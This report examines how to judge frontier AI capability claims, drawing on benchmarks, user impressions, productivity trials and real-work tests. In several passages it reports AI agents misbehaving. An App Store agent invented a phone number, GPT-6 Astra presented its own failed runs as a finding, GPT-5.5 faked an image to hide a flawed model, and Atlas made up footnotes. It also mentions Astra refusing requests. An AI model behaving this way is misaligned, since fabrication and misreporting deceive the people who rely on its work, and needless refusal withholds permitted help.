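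The proof has since become much easier to study. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to produce a version with about 76,000 lines, which also passed independent checks, according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026). On 2 December, the Berkeley mathematician Olga Holtz published a six-page explanation of the central argument, according to MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026). The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a solution and has not decided whether to award it. In its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), dated 4 December, the institute described the proof as formally verified but expected the path to rigorous human understanding to be arduous.

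Alpöge contributed a great deal. He writes in his note that he combined two ideas in a simplified setting and guided Claude to the corresponding situation in the real problem. Claude then "far outpaced" him. The argument builds on an older proof of an easier analogue, which relies on a property called multiplicity that is hard to find in the whole numbers. The ideas from the simplified setting led Alpöge and Claude to try imitating multiplicity with a chain of constructions called theta lifts, and Claude suggested using √X links for a sum of length X. Alpöge had not mastered all the mathematics and paraphrased Claude's summary for some parts, so even he could give only a partial account of who did what.

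The Cornell mathematician Steven Strogatz compared Alpöge and Claude to a skilful jockey on a very fast horse, in a news report quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*. Alpöge used an internal version of Claude, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The proof therefore shows what an expert and an unreleased model could do together, which may be far more than a customer could do with the public model.

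Mathematicians can document more fully which parts of the work they did. The Decoder's *GPT-5 allegedly solves open math problem without human help* describes how Johannes Schmitt labelled every paragraph of a 2025 paper as human- or AI-written and linked to the prompts and transcripts. The labelling took time and cannot fully settle who deserves credit when a person writes the prompt and selects the output, but it let readers see how the paper was produced.

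Anthropic disclosed in August that an earlier request to resolve the hypothesis had produced only a lesser result. Claude had also needed several attempts to translate the known proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean, according to TechRadar's *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code*. Outsiders can't calculate a success rate from these disclosures because they don't know which other famous problems AI companies have tried.

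Selection still cannot explain this result. A company that tries a hundred problems and announces its successes will tend to announce the easy ones, but mathematicians had singled out the Riemann hypothesis as exceptionally hard long before AI could attempt it. According to Understanding AI, expert forecasters had given only a 10% chance that anyone would solve another of the Clay Institute's prize problems by the end of the year. The proof is therefore strong evidence of a large advance in mathematics, but much weaker evidence about work that no computer can check.

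### Open-world evaluations

Most real work has no equivalent of Lean. For such work, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, proposed in May to keep the realism of a demonstration and document it like an experiment. They classify an evaluation by five criteria:

- whether it takes place in a live setting, with real users or services
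- whether the task would take a person days or weeks
- whether there are few enough tasks to study each one closely
- whether people may help with obstacles that have nothing to do with the ability being tested
- whether the evaluators mainly judge the result by reading the logs, the full record of what the AI did

Kapoor and colleagues treat no single criterion as decisive, so they include Anthropic's experiment in which Claude agents built a C compiler, a program that translates code for a computer to run, even though the agents worked in a closed environment. The project cost about $20,000, and people disagreed about the result. Enthusiasts compared the compiler with what AI had managed before, while critics compared it with what a competent compiler engineer would produce. Kapoor and colleagues therefore want evaluators to state which ability they are testing and what would follow from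 a success.

For their own trial, they asked an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. They were more interested in the certificates, forms, privacy policy and review than in the code. After two rehearsals that stopped before submission, the agent built a breathing-exercise app and submitted it in about 45 minutes. Apple approved it ten days later.

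Kapoor and colleagues also reported that people had stepped in five times, which an announcement could have left out. Four interventions were due to Apple's rules or a software crash. The fifth was due to a failure by the agent, which had lost track of login details it had already received. The researchers acknowledge that blaming the crash on the software was a judgement call, and a reader who disagrees can count two failures instead of one.

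Worse, the logs showed that when Apple's form asked for a phone number, the agent invented one instead of asking for it. Apple approved the app anyway, so nobody who looked only at the outcome would have noticed. The app also had a sound switch that did nothing. The logs also showed that building and submitting the app cost $25 of the roughly $1,000 total, and that the agent spent nearly all the rest checking whether Apple had finished its review.

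The researchers published the full logs so that others could check their account. But one success is not enough to estimate the agent's success rate reliably. Apple also raised no substantive objections, so the trial did not test how the agent would handle a rejection. Kapoor and colleagues recommend reporting success rates over many attempts or per dollar where possible. Trying ten more apps would give a first estimate of the agent's success rate, and would cost about $10,000 at the trial's price. The researchers think that changes to the agent's software could cut this to about $1,000.

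## What do users' impressions show?

Users try a new model on whatever they need done that week, so they find strengths and faults that nobody thought to test for. But their reports contradict each other, even when everyone is honest.

### Why honest users disagree

Much of the conflict comes from jaggedness, which means that a model can be strong on some tasks and weak on others that people find similar or easier. Suppose one model succeeds at 90% of proofs and 60% of business letters, and another succeeds at 60% of proofs and 90% of letters. Someone who needs four proofs for every letter will see the first model succeed 84% of the time and the second 66%. Someone who needs four letters for every proof will see the reverse. Each will recommend the model that works better for them, and neither can tell from their own work that the two are equally good on an even mix.

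Some of the reactions to GPT-6.2 Astra that thezvi collected fit this pattern. One user called it an excellent reviewer of code that other models had written, but didn't plan to let it build anything. Another thought that, for coding, it was as intelligent as the leading Claude models and wrote much more clearly, but had worse judgement.

People also disagree about how much a model's manner matters, and an insurer might pay extra for caution that irritates a software team. Every, which wanted finished software, complained that Astra stopped too soon. But the research firm SemiAnalysis reported that Astra scored 37.6% on the alignment part of the GDPx benchmark, four times the previous best. Much of the gain came from healthcare and insurance tasks, in which Astra asked for permission before acting and did not leak personal data.

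Experienced users have habits that fit an older model. They know how much detail it needs and which mistakes to look for. When they give their old prompts to a new model, they are comparing a model they have practised with for months to one they have just started using. Developers have to adapt too. In April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explained that, because each model behaves slightly differently, the company had begun tuning Claude Code, its coding product, a few weeks before releasing Opus 4.7.

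Two people describing the same model may also be using different settings. On 4 March 2026, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort in Claude Code from high to medium, and most users kept the new default. The change did not affect people who used the same model through the API, which lets other software call the model.

### Who posts a reaction, and when

People who post about a model in its first days tend to follow AI news and have strong opinions. Suppose 1,000 people try a new model, and 150 find it better than their old one, 50 find it worse and 800 notice little difference. If 20% of the pleased users, 40% of the disappointed ones and 1% of the rest post about it, readers will see 30 positive posts, 20 negative ones and 8 indifferent ones. The model will seem to divide opinion sharply, although 80% of its users noticed little difference.

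Surveys have a similar problem. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how AI had changed their work. Only about 2% of the people it emailed replied, while a much larger share of its own staff and contacts did. The typical respondent reported working three times as fast and producing 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the wording of the question. Heavier users of AI reported larger gains in value. METR's staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew of its earlier research on how people overestimate them.

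Enthusiastic posts may describe a gain in speed that is larger than the gain in value. A researcher can use AI to build an interactive dashboard far faster than before, but the dashboard may add little to the project. METR looked closely at seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could see public results from two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

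Early posts can also go out of date within days. One mathematics user in thezvi's collection found Astra "basically unusable at first" because it refused his requests, but good after an update. Later posts have a different bias, since many people who disliked the model will have stopped using it.

### METR's trial with experienced developers

Even a representative group of users could be wrong about how much a model helps them. Becker, Rush and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial for METR, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025).

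The researchers recruited 16 developers of large open-source projects, who had worked on their projects for an average of five years, and paid them $150 an hour. Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. For each task, the researchers then used a simulated coin flip to decide whether the developer could use AI. The developers completed 246 tasks, which took about two hours on average, and reported how long they had spent on each one. When they could use AI, they mostly chose Cursor, a code editor, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

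| Estimate | Effect of AI on completion time | Time for a task that takes 100 minutes without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | 39% shorter | 61 minutes |
| Forecast by machine learning experts | 38% shorter | 62 minutes |
| Developers' forecast | 24% shorter | 76 minutes |
| Developers' belief afterwards | 20% shorter | 80 minutes |
| Measured result | 19% longer | 119 minutes |

The developers predicted fairly well how long individual tasks would take, with a correlation of about 0.6 between their forecasts and the actual times. But they were wrong about whether AI made them faster or slower, and weeks of experience barely changed their minds. Screen recordings showed that with AI they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting, and checking the output. Some of them found this less tiring, which may be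 why it felt faster.

The slowdown does not apply to programming in general. Becker and colleagues found signs that AI helped least on the tasks the developers knew best, and the projects were large, averaging more than a million lines of code. The researchers thought AI might considerably speed up work on small new projects or unfamiliar code. The confidence interval for the slowdown was also wide, from 2% to 39% more time.

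The first trial also does not describe current models. METR started a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools and 57 developers, 10 of them from the first trial. They were paid $50 an hour and worked on more than 800 tasks. In February, METR (2026) estimated that AI had shortened the returning developers' tasks by 18%, with a confidence interval from 38% shorter to 9% longer. For the new recruits, the estimate was 4% shorter, with an interval from 15% shorter to 9% longer. Both intervals include zero change.

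METR considers these estimates unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One said they avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. For example, suppose AI halves the time for 50 of a developer's 100 equally long tasks and makes no difference to the rest. The true saving is 25%, but if the developer holds back half of the tasks that AI speeds up, the trial will find a saving of only 17%.

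Some developers also worked on something else while their AI agents were running, which made it hard to measure how long a task took. METR thinks the true speedup was probably larger than its estimates, and its *Progress Report* (2026) says the newer data suggest "material acceleration". The 19% slowdown from the earlier study is therefore not a reliable measure of the effect of today's AI. But the same study also found that skilled people can use a tool for weeks and still be wrong about whether it saves them time, although it included only 16 developers.

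### How expectations change judgements

Expectations may explain part of such errors. In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022) told people that an AI would help them with word puzzles by adjusting the difficulty to suit them, but there was no AI and nothing adjusted the puzzles.

In the first experiment, the researchers recruited 369 people and analysed the results of 255. One group expected no help. A second group believed that the puzzles would adapt to their mistakes. They expected to do better than the first group and thought afterwards that they had. A third group believed that an AI was reading their stress levels through a webcam, but their ratings did not differ significantly from the first group's. All three groups solved about 70% of the puzzles.

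The second experiment, with 100 people (75 in the analysis), had a clearer result. Each person solved 40 puzzles with the imaginary webcam AI and 40 without it. They expected to solve about 24 with the AI and 21 without. They solved about 24 either way, but afterwards rated their performance with the AI higher. People who expected the AI to help them more did slightly better with it, so belief may have affected some people's performance as well as their ratings.

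These experiments show that people can sincerely report an improvement when nothing has changed. They cannot show how much of a user's enthusiasm for a real model is a placebo effect, because real models help with many tasks. High expectations can also lower people's opinions. Kosch and colleagues cite a study by Michalco and colleagues in which people judged an unenjoyable game more harshly if they had seen good ratings for it. Promises made at a launch may likewise lead users to judge a decent model more harshly.

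In *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness* (Pataranutaporn, Liu et al., 2023), participants all used the same chatbot, but each was told that it had caring motives, manipulative motives or no motives. People who believed it cared found it more trustworthy and empathetic, and thought it performed better. According to MIT News, the description also changed how people behaved towards the chatbot, and therefore how it replied. Someone who expects a brilliant model may give it harder problems and more context, and so get better answers.

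### When users think a model has got worse

In the spring of 2023, many users became convinced that GPT-4 had declined since its release. OpenAI denied making it worse. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) then compared the March and June versions and seemed to prove the users right. In the first version of the paper, GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, which Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* called a complete reversal.

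But all 500 numbers in that test were prime, so a model could get full marks by always answering "yes". The Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) repeated the test with 500 composite numbers, which are products of smaller numbers. They reported in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that the March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "composite", without either version checking the number.

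Chen and colleagues later added 500 composite numbers of their own, and accuracy then fell from 84.0% to 51.1%. This apparently large loss of ability depends on the choice of numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor had left out composite numbers with small factors. Chen and colleagues drew theirs from all composite numbers between 1,000 and 20,000, about two thirds of which are divisible by 2 or 5 and so can be recognized by their last digit. A model that spotted only these and called everything else prime would score about 84%, the same as the March version. The March version's score therefore required no more skill than that, though this doesn't prove that it worked that way.

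GPT-4's behaviour had clearly changed. The June version did not reason step by step when asked, and its average answer shrank from 638 characters to 4. It also got better at questions that require combining several facts. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that the study gave no evidence of lost capability, but they didn't dismiss the users. People spend a long time finding prompts that work, and a change in behaviour can make those prompts useless, even if a different prompt would still get the right answer.

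Two years later, users complained that Claude had got worse, and this time the developer confirmed a problem. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traced the complaints to three bugs in August and early September. One sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer texts. Another occasionally inserted Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third sometimes removed the most likely next word from the model's options.

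The first bug also shows how users can give opposite reports of the same model and all be right. It affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first and 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. Once a request had gone to the wrong server, the user's follow-up requests were likely to go there too, so some people got repeated bad answers while others noticed nothing. Anthropic's tests missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. The company stated that it never lowers quality because of high demand.

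In the spring of 2026, users of Claude Code complained again. Anthropic found two causes besides the lower default effort. A bug made Claude discard its earlier reasoning on every turn once a session had been idle for an hour, which made it forgetful and repetitive. This resembles the memory loss that lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3. An instruction to keep answers short also hurt coding, with a 3% drop on one test. Willison wrote that the complaints were "grounded in real problems", although the models did not cause them. All three changes were in the software around the models, so tests through the API would have found nothing wrong.

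Confirmed cases like these don't show how often such complaints are right, because a company that investigates and finds nothing has little reason to publish a long report.

### How to make impressions more reliable

Users are good at noticing when a product changes and at finding failures that no benchmark covers. In 2026, Anthropic did not reproduce the faults at first in its internal use and tests, and it credited users who had sent feedback or posted specific examples that others could repeat. A complaint such as "Claude feels dumber this week" gives an engineer very little to test, so a useful report includes the prompt, the answer and the date.

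A blind comparison of two models removes much of the effect of expectations. A colleague can run both models on the same tasks, remove the names and shuffle the answers. If the new model wins 15 of 20 comparisons, chance is an unlikely explanation, since a fair coin lands heads at least 15 times in 20 tosses only about 2% of the time. Chatbot Arena also hides the names of models. But regular users may recognise a model by its style, and a quick choice between two answers can favour a pleasant manner over a correct result. Such a choice also reveals little about how well a model handles a project that takes days.

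It helps to choose the tasks before the new model comes out, and to include some that the old model handled well. Many people try a new model on whatever the old one has just failed. If the old model fails at random 30% of the time, it would succeed at 70% of those failed tasks on a second try, so an identical model with a new name would look like a big improvement. This selection can also make a model look worse. One user in thezvi's collection asks Astra only when GPT-6.2 Sol has failed, so he sees Astra mainly on difficult problems. Running each task several times with both models, at recorded settings, avoids most of these errors.

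Saved transcripts let other people check a judgement, and sometimes correct it. Chen and colleagues published their prompts and GPT-4's answers, so Narayanan and Kapoor could read how the March version had reached its answer that 19,997 was prime. It had listed the primes it needed to check, up to 139, but did none of the divisions before answering that no prime on the list divided the number.

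## Does a higher score mean better performance at real work?

Models with higher benchmark scores usually do better at real work, but the scores can greatly overstate how much of that work a model can finish on its own. Hundreds of experts helped build GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks. GPT-5.2 soon matched industry professionals on it, yet Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (February 2026) observed that AI's economic effects remained muted.

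Benchmark makers need tasks they can grade quickly and repeatedly, so they tend to choose ones with clear instructions and a definite end. Timothy B. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that in real workplaces one task often depends on another, goals change along the way, and people may disagree about whether the result is good. Nathan Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own list of similar differences between its tasks and real ones. A program can score every METR task, none involves other AI agents, and few require the model to use a limited resource efficiently.

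### Epoch's test on its own staff's tasks

One way around this is to give models work that an organisation already does and judge the results as if an employee had submitted them. Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, tried this in February with three tasks. Claude Code rebuilt an interactive website for an economic model, but the new version's predictions differed greatly from the original's. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an article that Ho would still rather have rewritten from scratch after giving it about forty comments. ChatGPT Atlas, a browser that can operate websites, copied an article into the newsletter service Substack but made up the footnotes. Ho put the chance that AI would manage each task by the end of 2026 at 5% or 10%.

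Epoch then expanded the idea to 11 tasks and six models. The tasks covered graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model got about as much context as a new employee would, along with its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

Epoch scored the models' work against a list of requirements it would also apply to an employee's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports the October results. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for the lead, each meeting 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch would hand over a task only at 100%. If an employee had submitted any of this work, Epoch would have rejected it or returned it for revision.

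The models did best at coding and data analysis and worst where they had to use judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style but produced a chart too crowded to read easily.

A model can meet most of a task's requirements on average and still rarely meet all of them. Suppose a task has ten requirements and a model has a 65% chance of meeting each one, independently of the others. It will meet all ten only 1.3% of the time. At 90% per requirement, that rises to 35%, and at 99%, to 90%. So a model's rubric score can rise a long way while almost none of its work is fit to use, and then most of the work becomes usable within a few more points. Real requirements aren't independent,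 but there is a similar gap in the results on AA-Briefcase, a benchmark of 91 office tasks built from thousands of emails, chat messages and meeting transcripts. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that Claude Fable 5 met the largest share of the requirements but met all of them on only 3% of the tasks. Stronger models also made mistakes that were harder to spot, such as missing a detail that they could find only by combining several documents.

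Epoch repeated its test in November with six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Those two lead the ECI, but none of the six met the standard for employees (Hong 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). OpenAI had reported that Astra beat its predecessor on GDPval v2. According to IBTimes UK, the company had trained Astra to follow the templates that professionals use for slides and spreadsheets. Epoch's and OpenAI's results can both be correct, because a model can improve a good deal at professional tasks and still not do them well enough to work without supervision.

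Epoch's test covers only a few tasks from one research organisation, and its conditions are stricter than ordinary use, in which a colleague would answer questions and comment on a draft. Epoch also removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try, and staff now partly automate that step. Removing such tasks makes sense for tracking what AI still can't do, but if Epoch keeps removing the tasks that models master, "no model meets the standard" will stay true until a model can do the hardest task, however many others AI has taken over by then.

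### Paid freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index covers a much wider range of work. It contains 240 projects, worth $144,000 in total, that freelancers had done for pay in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* explains that human evaluators compare the AI's work on each project with a professional's version. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good.

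When the index began, the best AI agent had an automation rate of 2.5%. Eight months later, Claude Fable 5 reached 16.1%, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%. The evaluators had judged only 218 of Fable's projects when the US government restricted access to the model, but even if Fable had failed all the others, its rate would have been 14.6%.

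A client still could not hand a typical project to any of these models. But the best success rate rose more than sixfold in eight months, so progress on real work can be fast even when most attempts fail.

The evaluators' work is expensive, and the Center for AI Safety tested whether AI models could replace them. The AI judges ranked the models correctly but scored them far too generously, giving GPT-5.5 a score almost three times too high. On one architecture project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a building while its 3D model was flawed. A judge has to inspect the 3D file to notice this, and current models are bad at operating 3D software. Any measure of real work that relies on AI grading may therefore give scores that are too high.

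### OpenAI's figures for its own research tasks

AI companies have better data on real work than anyone else, because their staff use the models all day. In November, OpenAI published the share of research tasks that its agents complete without human intervention, grouped by how long each task would take a person. The first two rows of this table come from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. The last two rows are rough estimates calculated from the first two using METR's time-horizon curve, assuming that typical tasks in the two groups take 2.8 and 5.7 hours.

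| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% time horizon | about 50 minutes | about 2 hours 10 minutes |
| Implied 80% time horizon | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

Success on long tasks more than doubled, and the 50% horizon grew about 2.6 times in seven months, but the 80% horizon barely changed. Success rates now fall more slowly as tasks get longer. Agents have therefore improved a lot on work they used to fail, but on this estimate, the length of task they can do reliably has increased only a little. The 80% figures are less certain because they extend the curve to tasks much shorter than any in the two groups.

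Success also depends heavily on the kind of work. Agents succeeded at monitoring training runs 79% of the time, but at writing code for inference systems, which run a finished model for users, only 25% of the time. Between August and October, they succeeded at 69% of communication tasks, 58% of analysis tasks and 43% of tasks building research infrastructure. A single success rate for "AI research" therefore depends on how many tasks of each kind the staff happened to delegate.

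Some apparently finished tasks contained mistakes that took people considerable work to correct. OpenAI also acknowledged that agents still struggle with research judgement and with planning experiments. Epoch's InnovationEval tests those abilities more directly by having models try to invent a training technique as good as one in a recent paper they have never seen. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that, in early results, the best attempts achieved 15% of the improvement the human technique produced, although the models used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time on experiments. A model that completes nearly half of the two-to-four-hour tasks researchers give it can therefore still be poor at deciding what research to do.

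### Ramez Naam's argument

On 20 November 2026, METR published an update with new long tasks and estimated that models' time horizons double every 3.6 months, which is a tenfold increase per year. But models did worse on tasks that need judgement and give slow feedback, and a lot of professional work is like that.

Technologist and writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that trends like METR's badly overstate what AI can do in practice. He estimates the 80% time horizon of current models using a rule of thumb that METR's measure doubles with every five additional points on the ECI. He then compares this estimate with figures from inside two AI companies. At 80% success, agents handle tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Naam raised the OpenAI figure above the company's own to account for ambiguous or impossible tasks and faulty tools.

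The estimate from the ECI is 41 times Google's figure and 33 times OpenAI's. A factor of 33 is the difference between 16 minutes and almost nine hours, or about five doublings. That equals 25 points on the ECI, slightly more than the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI soon takes over AI research, overestimated real task lengths by a factor of more than 100.

Naam expected some gap, because the two kinds of figure measure time differently. METR bases its task lengths on how long generally skilled programmers take, and someone who already knows the field may be up to ten times faster. If the full factor of ten applies, only a three- or fourfold gap remains, which is six or seven months of growth at METR's latest rate.

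The size of the gap matters less than whether it is closing. If time horizons on real work grew as fast as those on benchmarks, even a 33-fold gap would mean a delay of about a year and a half. Epoch AI's February article cites a precedent from METR, which found that horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than its headline figures but had grown about as fast. Naam replies that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than either the METR trend or *AI 2027* predicted.

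Growth at OpenAI was slower than METR's rate at either success rate, but how much slower depends on which one is used. In the calculation from OpenAI's two groups of tasks, the 50% horizon doubles about every five months, while the 80% horizon would take more than a year and a half to double. METR's doubling time of 3.6 months would have produced an almost fourfold increase between March and October. Naam's choice of 80% makes the difference look larger, but it is sensible for anyone who wants to delegate work without checking all of it.

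His critics can object that staff give agents harder work as the models improve, which holds the success rate down. Suppose agents' success rises from 40% to 70% on easy tasks and from 10% to 40% on hard ones, while the share of hard tasks grows from 20% to 80%. Overall success rises only from 34% to 46%, although it would have reached 64% on the original mix. Sorting tasks by length removes part of this problem, but two three-hour tasks can differ greatly in difficulty.

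The bias can also go the other way, because staff learn what agents do well and may stop giving them other tasks. OpenAI could find out which effect is larger by running its October models on a sample of March tasks. Until someone does that, Naam's evidence is strong on how little agents complete reliably today, but weaker on how fast that is changing.

Another common reply is that companies adopt new technology slowly. The Faster, Please! article *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* argued after an earlier METR record that such results alone would not persuade American companies to hand work over to AI. Slow adoption can explain why a capable model has had little effect on the economy, but not Naam's figures, which come from tasks that people at AI companies had already given to the models.

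### More code, but not as much more software

Even when AI makes a task faster, the organisation may not produce much more. Demirer, Musolff and Yang reported in September 2026 that AI had raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads.

These numbers could mean that much of the extra code was worth little, but they could also occur if the code was good, because writing code is only part of the work of releasing software. Suppose coding takes 35% of the time, and planning, reviewing and testing take the rest. If AI lets programmers write 2.8 times as much code in the same time, an increase of 180%, a release that used to take 100 hours now takes 65 + 35/2.8, or 77.5 hours, so the team can produce 29% more releases. Even if coding took no time, the team could produce only 54% more releases unless AI also sped up the other steps.

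Most coding benchmarks test the step that has become faster. To know whether a new model will increase its output, a company has to find out what limits that output, and METR's trial with experienced developers showed that people can misjudge even whether AI saves them time. Downloads are closer to what matters than lines of code, but they respond more slowly and depend on how many people want another app, so flat downloads are weak evidence about the models' ability.

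### Does a benchmark predict anything outside itself?

A test has predictive validity if its scores predict some other outcome that people care about. Employers check an entrance exam for this by seeing whether applicants with high marks later do better at the job.

Zhu's method of hiding one benchmark and predicting it from the others shows how to avoid misleading results in such a check. He tested the predictions on models that he had not used to fit the method. Each time, he also recalculated the underlying factors without those models, because factors calculated from all the data would already have contained information about them. He compared the results with those of simpler predictors, including one that used little more than the release date. This comparison is necessary because newer models are better at almost everything, so nearly any benchmark will seem to predict nearly any other.

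Zhu's study predicted scores on hidden benchmarks, not performance at real work. The predictions were also fairly easy, because when Zhu hid one of the four work-like benchmarks, the other three were still among the predictors. Zhu notes that hiding all four at once would be a sharper test.

The same method would work with a real outcome in place of the hidden benchmark. The freelance projects allow a small illustration with three models, for which ECI scores are also available:

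| Model | ECI | Automation rate on freelance projects |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 153.1 | 1.25% |
| GPT-5.5 | 158.7 | 6.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 16.1% |

The first two results can be used to forecast the third. The forecast uses odds because a percentage cannot rise past 100. Between Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.5, the odds grew by a factor of about 1.35 for each ECI point. GPT-5.5's rate of 6.3% corresponds to odds of 0.063/0.937, or 0.067. Fable 5 is 3.8 points above GPT-5.5, so if that trend continued, its odds would be 1.35^3.8, or about 3.1, times as high. That gives a forecast of 17%, close to the actual 16.1%.

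Release dates alone would have given a worse forecast. GPT-5.5 came out a little over five months after Gemini 3 Pro, and Fable 5 followed 47 days later. If the odds had kept growing at the same daily rate, Fable 5 would have reached only about 10%. The ECI therefore seems to contain information about freelance work beyond what release dates provide.

Three models are far too few to establish this, and a small change in the results could change the forecast a lot. Gemini completed only three of 240 projects (1.25%). If it had completed six, the forecast for Fable 5 would have been about 11%. A proper test would need dozens of models, all running in the same harness, and forecasts published before anyone judged the projects.

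A score that predicts performance well across many models may still not help someone choose between the two best. In October, Mantell and Stewart put GPT-6 Astra at 169 points on the ECI and Claude Fable 5.1 at 166, but the two models were roughly tied on Epoch's own work.

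## Why can outsiders not simply check the developer's claims?

Epoch could try GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 on its own work because both models were on sale. Many capability claims are harder to check. The developer may share the model with only a few partners, test one version and release another, or have the only data relevant to the claim. Outsiders then usually need the developer's help to check the claim, which makes them dependent on the company they are checking.

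### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and described it as exceptionally good at finding software bugs that people had overlooked, according to Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits*. The company considered the model too powerful for general release and gave access to selected organisations through a cybersecurity programme called Project Glasswing, so most people who argued about Mythos had never used it.

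The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was among the few outsiders who could test Claude Mythos Preview. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* covers two kinds of test. In the first, the model has to break into a small system and retrieve a hidden "flag". Mythos succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. It solved more than 85% of easier tasks, but GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did about as well on those, according to UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It’s Hyped Up to Be?*

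The second test was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to complete the whole attack, which it did in 3 of 10 runs. It completed an average of 22 steps, while the next best model, Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

In May, AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed the same attack in 6 of 10 runs. With so few runs, the improvement could be luck, since two equally good models would differ by three or more runs about a quarter of the time. A second simulated network provided better evidence of progress. No model had completed it before, and the newer version did so in 3 of 10 runs (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). Both versions had the same name, so people quoting the April and May results could seem to disagree about one model.

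AISI's networks were easier to attack than many real ones because they had no active defenders and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. But the test may have understated what Mythos could do. Each run was limited to 100 million tokens, and the model was still making progress as it approached that limit, so an attacker who used more tokens might get further. Such runs are expensive, and AISI gave several older models only five at the full limit.

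### Was Mythos above the trend?

METR estimated a 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Mythos, with a confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Gary Marcus, who had called GPT-5 overhyped, argued that Mythos was close to the existing trend. METR's estimate fits his argument, because Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours in February, and if horizons double every four months, the best model two months later should reach about 17 hours.

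The interval for Mythos is also consistent with very different conclusions. Its lower end, 8.5 hours, is below the estimate for Opus 4.6, and its upper end, 55 hours, is more than four times that estimate. METR had too few long tasks to narrow the interval and considered any measurement above 16 hours unreliable.

*Over eight months of progress in two* reached the opposite conclusion from Marcus. It converted the rise in ECI score from Opus 4.6 to Mythos into time horizons, which gave 2.86 doublings in two months and a horizon of 87 hours. That is well above the top of METR's interval, although METR's tasks could hardly have confirmed such a long horizon. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, said only that Mythos might mark an acceleration. He noted that it was a single data point, and that an unusually large increase in training computation, which Anthropic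 might be unable to repeat, could explain the jump.

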